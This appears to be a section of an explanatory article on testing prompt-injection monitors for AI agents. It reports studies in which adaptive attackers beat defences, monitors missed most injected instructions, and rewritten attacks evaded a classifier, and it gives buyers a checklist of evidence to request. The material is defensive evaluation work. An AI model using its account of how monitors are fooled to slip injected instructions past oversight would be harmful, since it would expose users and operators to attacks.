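Web agents, which operate websites for their users, have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let an attacker who knew each defence revise a hostile pop-up up to ten times. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Some defences examined only a screenshot, but the harmful web address was in the page's code, so better judgement alone would not have let them detect it.

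*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for fixed checks on outputs, though a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a hostile email.

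### Keeping a threshold when the text changes

A monitor can also fail when nobody is adapting to it, simply because the text differs from the text its developer used to set the threshold. Biswas set each monitor's threshold on standalone prompts, at a level that flagged about 1% of the harmless ones, and kept it for other datasets. These are the shares of attacks that each monitor missed:

| Monitor | Standalone injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful content added to documents | Changed behaviour requested in documents |
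|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million parameters) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22 million parameters) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

The last column covers instructions that override the assistant's task without containing anything harmful, such as a request to answer in another language. All four monitors missed most of these attacks, but for different reasons.

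Suppose a judge gives three harmless documents scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and three attacks scores of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Every attack scores higher than every harmless document, but a threshold of 0.05 misses all three attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 catches them without a false alarm.

Suppose a classifier gives three harmless documents scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, and three attacks scores of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.50. A threshold low enough to catch every attack also flags two of the harmless documents. No threshold separates the attacks from the harmless documents, so the developer needs a better classifier.

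Biswas measured the ranking on the same scale as Gupta and Tembey, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the attacks in the last column, the judge scored 0.91, the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 scored 0.63 and 0.59, and ProtectAI-v2 scored 0.42. ProtectAI-v2 therefore tended to give the harmless documents higher suspicion scores than the attacks.

Biswas then reset the classifiers' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents. At these stricter thresholds, which produced far fewer false alarms, the classifiers missed between 96% and 100% of these attacks, more than before. The judge should benefit from a new threshold, since it ranked the documents well and had flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. But Biswas doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a new threshold, and a ranking score of 0.91 doesn't guarantee that it would be low.

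### Misses that look like confident approvals

An operator might send uncertain cases to a person. To find out whether that would help, Biswas measured how confident the monitors were about the attacks they missed. If M is the set of missed attacks, |M| is the number of attacks in it, and pᵢ is the probability of an attack that the monitor gave to attack i, the severity is

S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M

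If a monitor misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the severity is (0.999 + 0.998 + 0.997) / 3 = 0.998. In Biswas's tests, severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00, although the miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a monitor misses an attack only when the attack's score is below the threshold *t*, which puts its severity above 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so every attack it missed had a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the classifiers' missed attacks had average scores 2 to 30 times lower than their thresholds. Most of the misses were therefore not borderline, and a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a person would let many of them through.

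The usual measure of calibration compares a monitor's stated probabilities with how often attacks occur, averaged over all inputs, so it can hide large errors on the attacks themselves. On a set of documents, some with added harmful content, Prompt-Guard-2 had an average error of 0.06, because most of the documents were harmless and received low scores. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.91.

Biswas also had a language model rewrite attacks to sound like ordinary document text. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 59% of the attacks before rewriting and 99% after, but the share that worked on a small protected model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. Making an attack less conspicuous can also make it less effective, so a useful test has to measure both whether the monitor misses an attack and whether the protected model acts on it.

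### When attacks are rare

A company's monitor checks a million documents, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. It misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. Of the 100 attacks it catches 80, and of the 999,900 harmless documents it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

Staff would have to check about 126 alarms to find one attack. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half the alarms to be real.

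Current models can have false-positive rates well above 1%. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used leading models to judge web pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 about 4% to 5%. Different instructions or thresholds might lower these rates, but the operator would have to check how many more attacks the judge then missed.

### When attackers try again

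If a monitor misses 5% of attacks and an attacker makes 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past it is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Kurakin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacks in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no stored strategies, and in 5% when the attacker could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. An operator who protects many customers with the same monitor should expect attackers to reuse an attack that works on one customer against the others.

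### When two monitors make the same mistakes

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, but only if their errors are independent. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the first monitor misses 10% of attacks and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 5%. Blocking whatever either monitor flags also increases false alarms. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents could together flag up to 2%.

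Two monitors' separate miss rates don't show how many attacks both miss. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 104 of the 150 attacks that tried to change the assistant's behaviour. The number that both missed could be anywhere from 58 to 104, and would be about 72 if their errors were independent.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that combined monitors are harder to evade when they rely on different kinds of evidence, such as the wording of a text and where it came from. This is a sensible way to choose monitors, but an adaptive attacker will look for text that gets past all of them. A developer therefore has to attack the combination directly to estimate how often it misses, and can't just multiply the monitors' separate miss rates.

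### What a buyer or reviewer should ask to see

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. It requires testers to report how much ordinary work the system can still do and how often it asks the user for approval, as well as the success rate of the attacks. A buyer of an email monitor can ask for similar evidence:

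1. The success rate of the same attacks with the monitor switched off. If they fail without the monitor, the test reveals nothing about it. The researchers behind *RAISED* (2026), a method for training models to resist injection, ran an adaptive attack program that made no progress against most of the systems they tried. They declined to count this as evidence of security.

2. A description of the attackers. It should state which model wrote the attacks, whether skilled people also took part, what they knew about the monitor and what feedback they received. Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are more useful than a single figure.

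3. The threshold, the data used to set it, and confirmation that the developer fixed it before the test. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a recent set of tests for monitors, meets this requirement but leaves out adaptive attackers, so a good result on it is only part of the evidence.

4. False alarms on the buyer's own harmless emails, with the number tested. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* emails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A clean result on 300 emails is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.008% would take about 37,500 emails without a false alarm.

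5. For a combination of monitors, the number of attacks that all of them missed, and the result of an adaptive attack on the whole combination.

If the monitor is the only safeguard before an action that can't be undone, one working attack within the agreed number of attempts should count as failure. The developer would then have to add a fixed rule or take that action away from the assistant. A repaired monitor needs a new round of adaptive attacks, since it may block the attack that worked and still miss others.

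If other safeguards limit the damage, the buyer can accept some misses. The monitor should still fail if it doesn't clearly reduce successful attacks over the number of attempts a real attacker could make, or if it raises more alarms than staff can check. A vendor who offers only results on fixed attacks has not yet shown whether the monitor passes.
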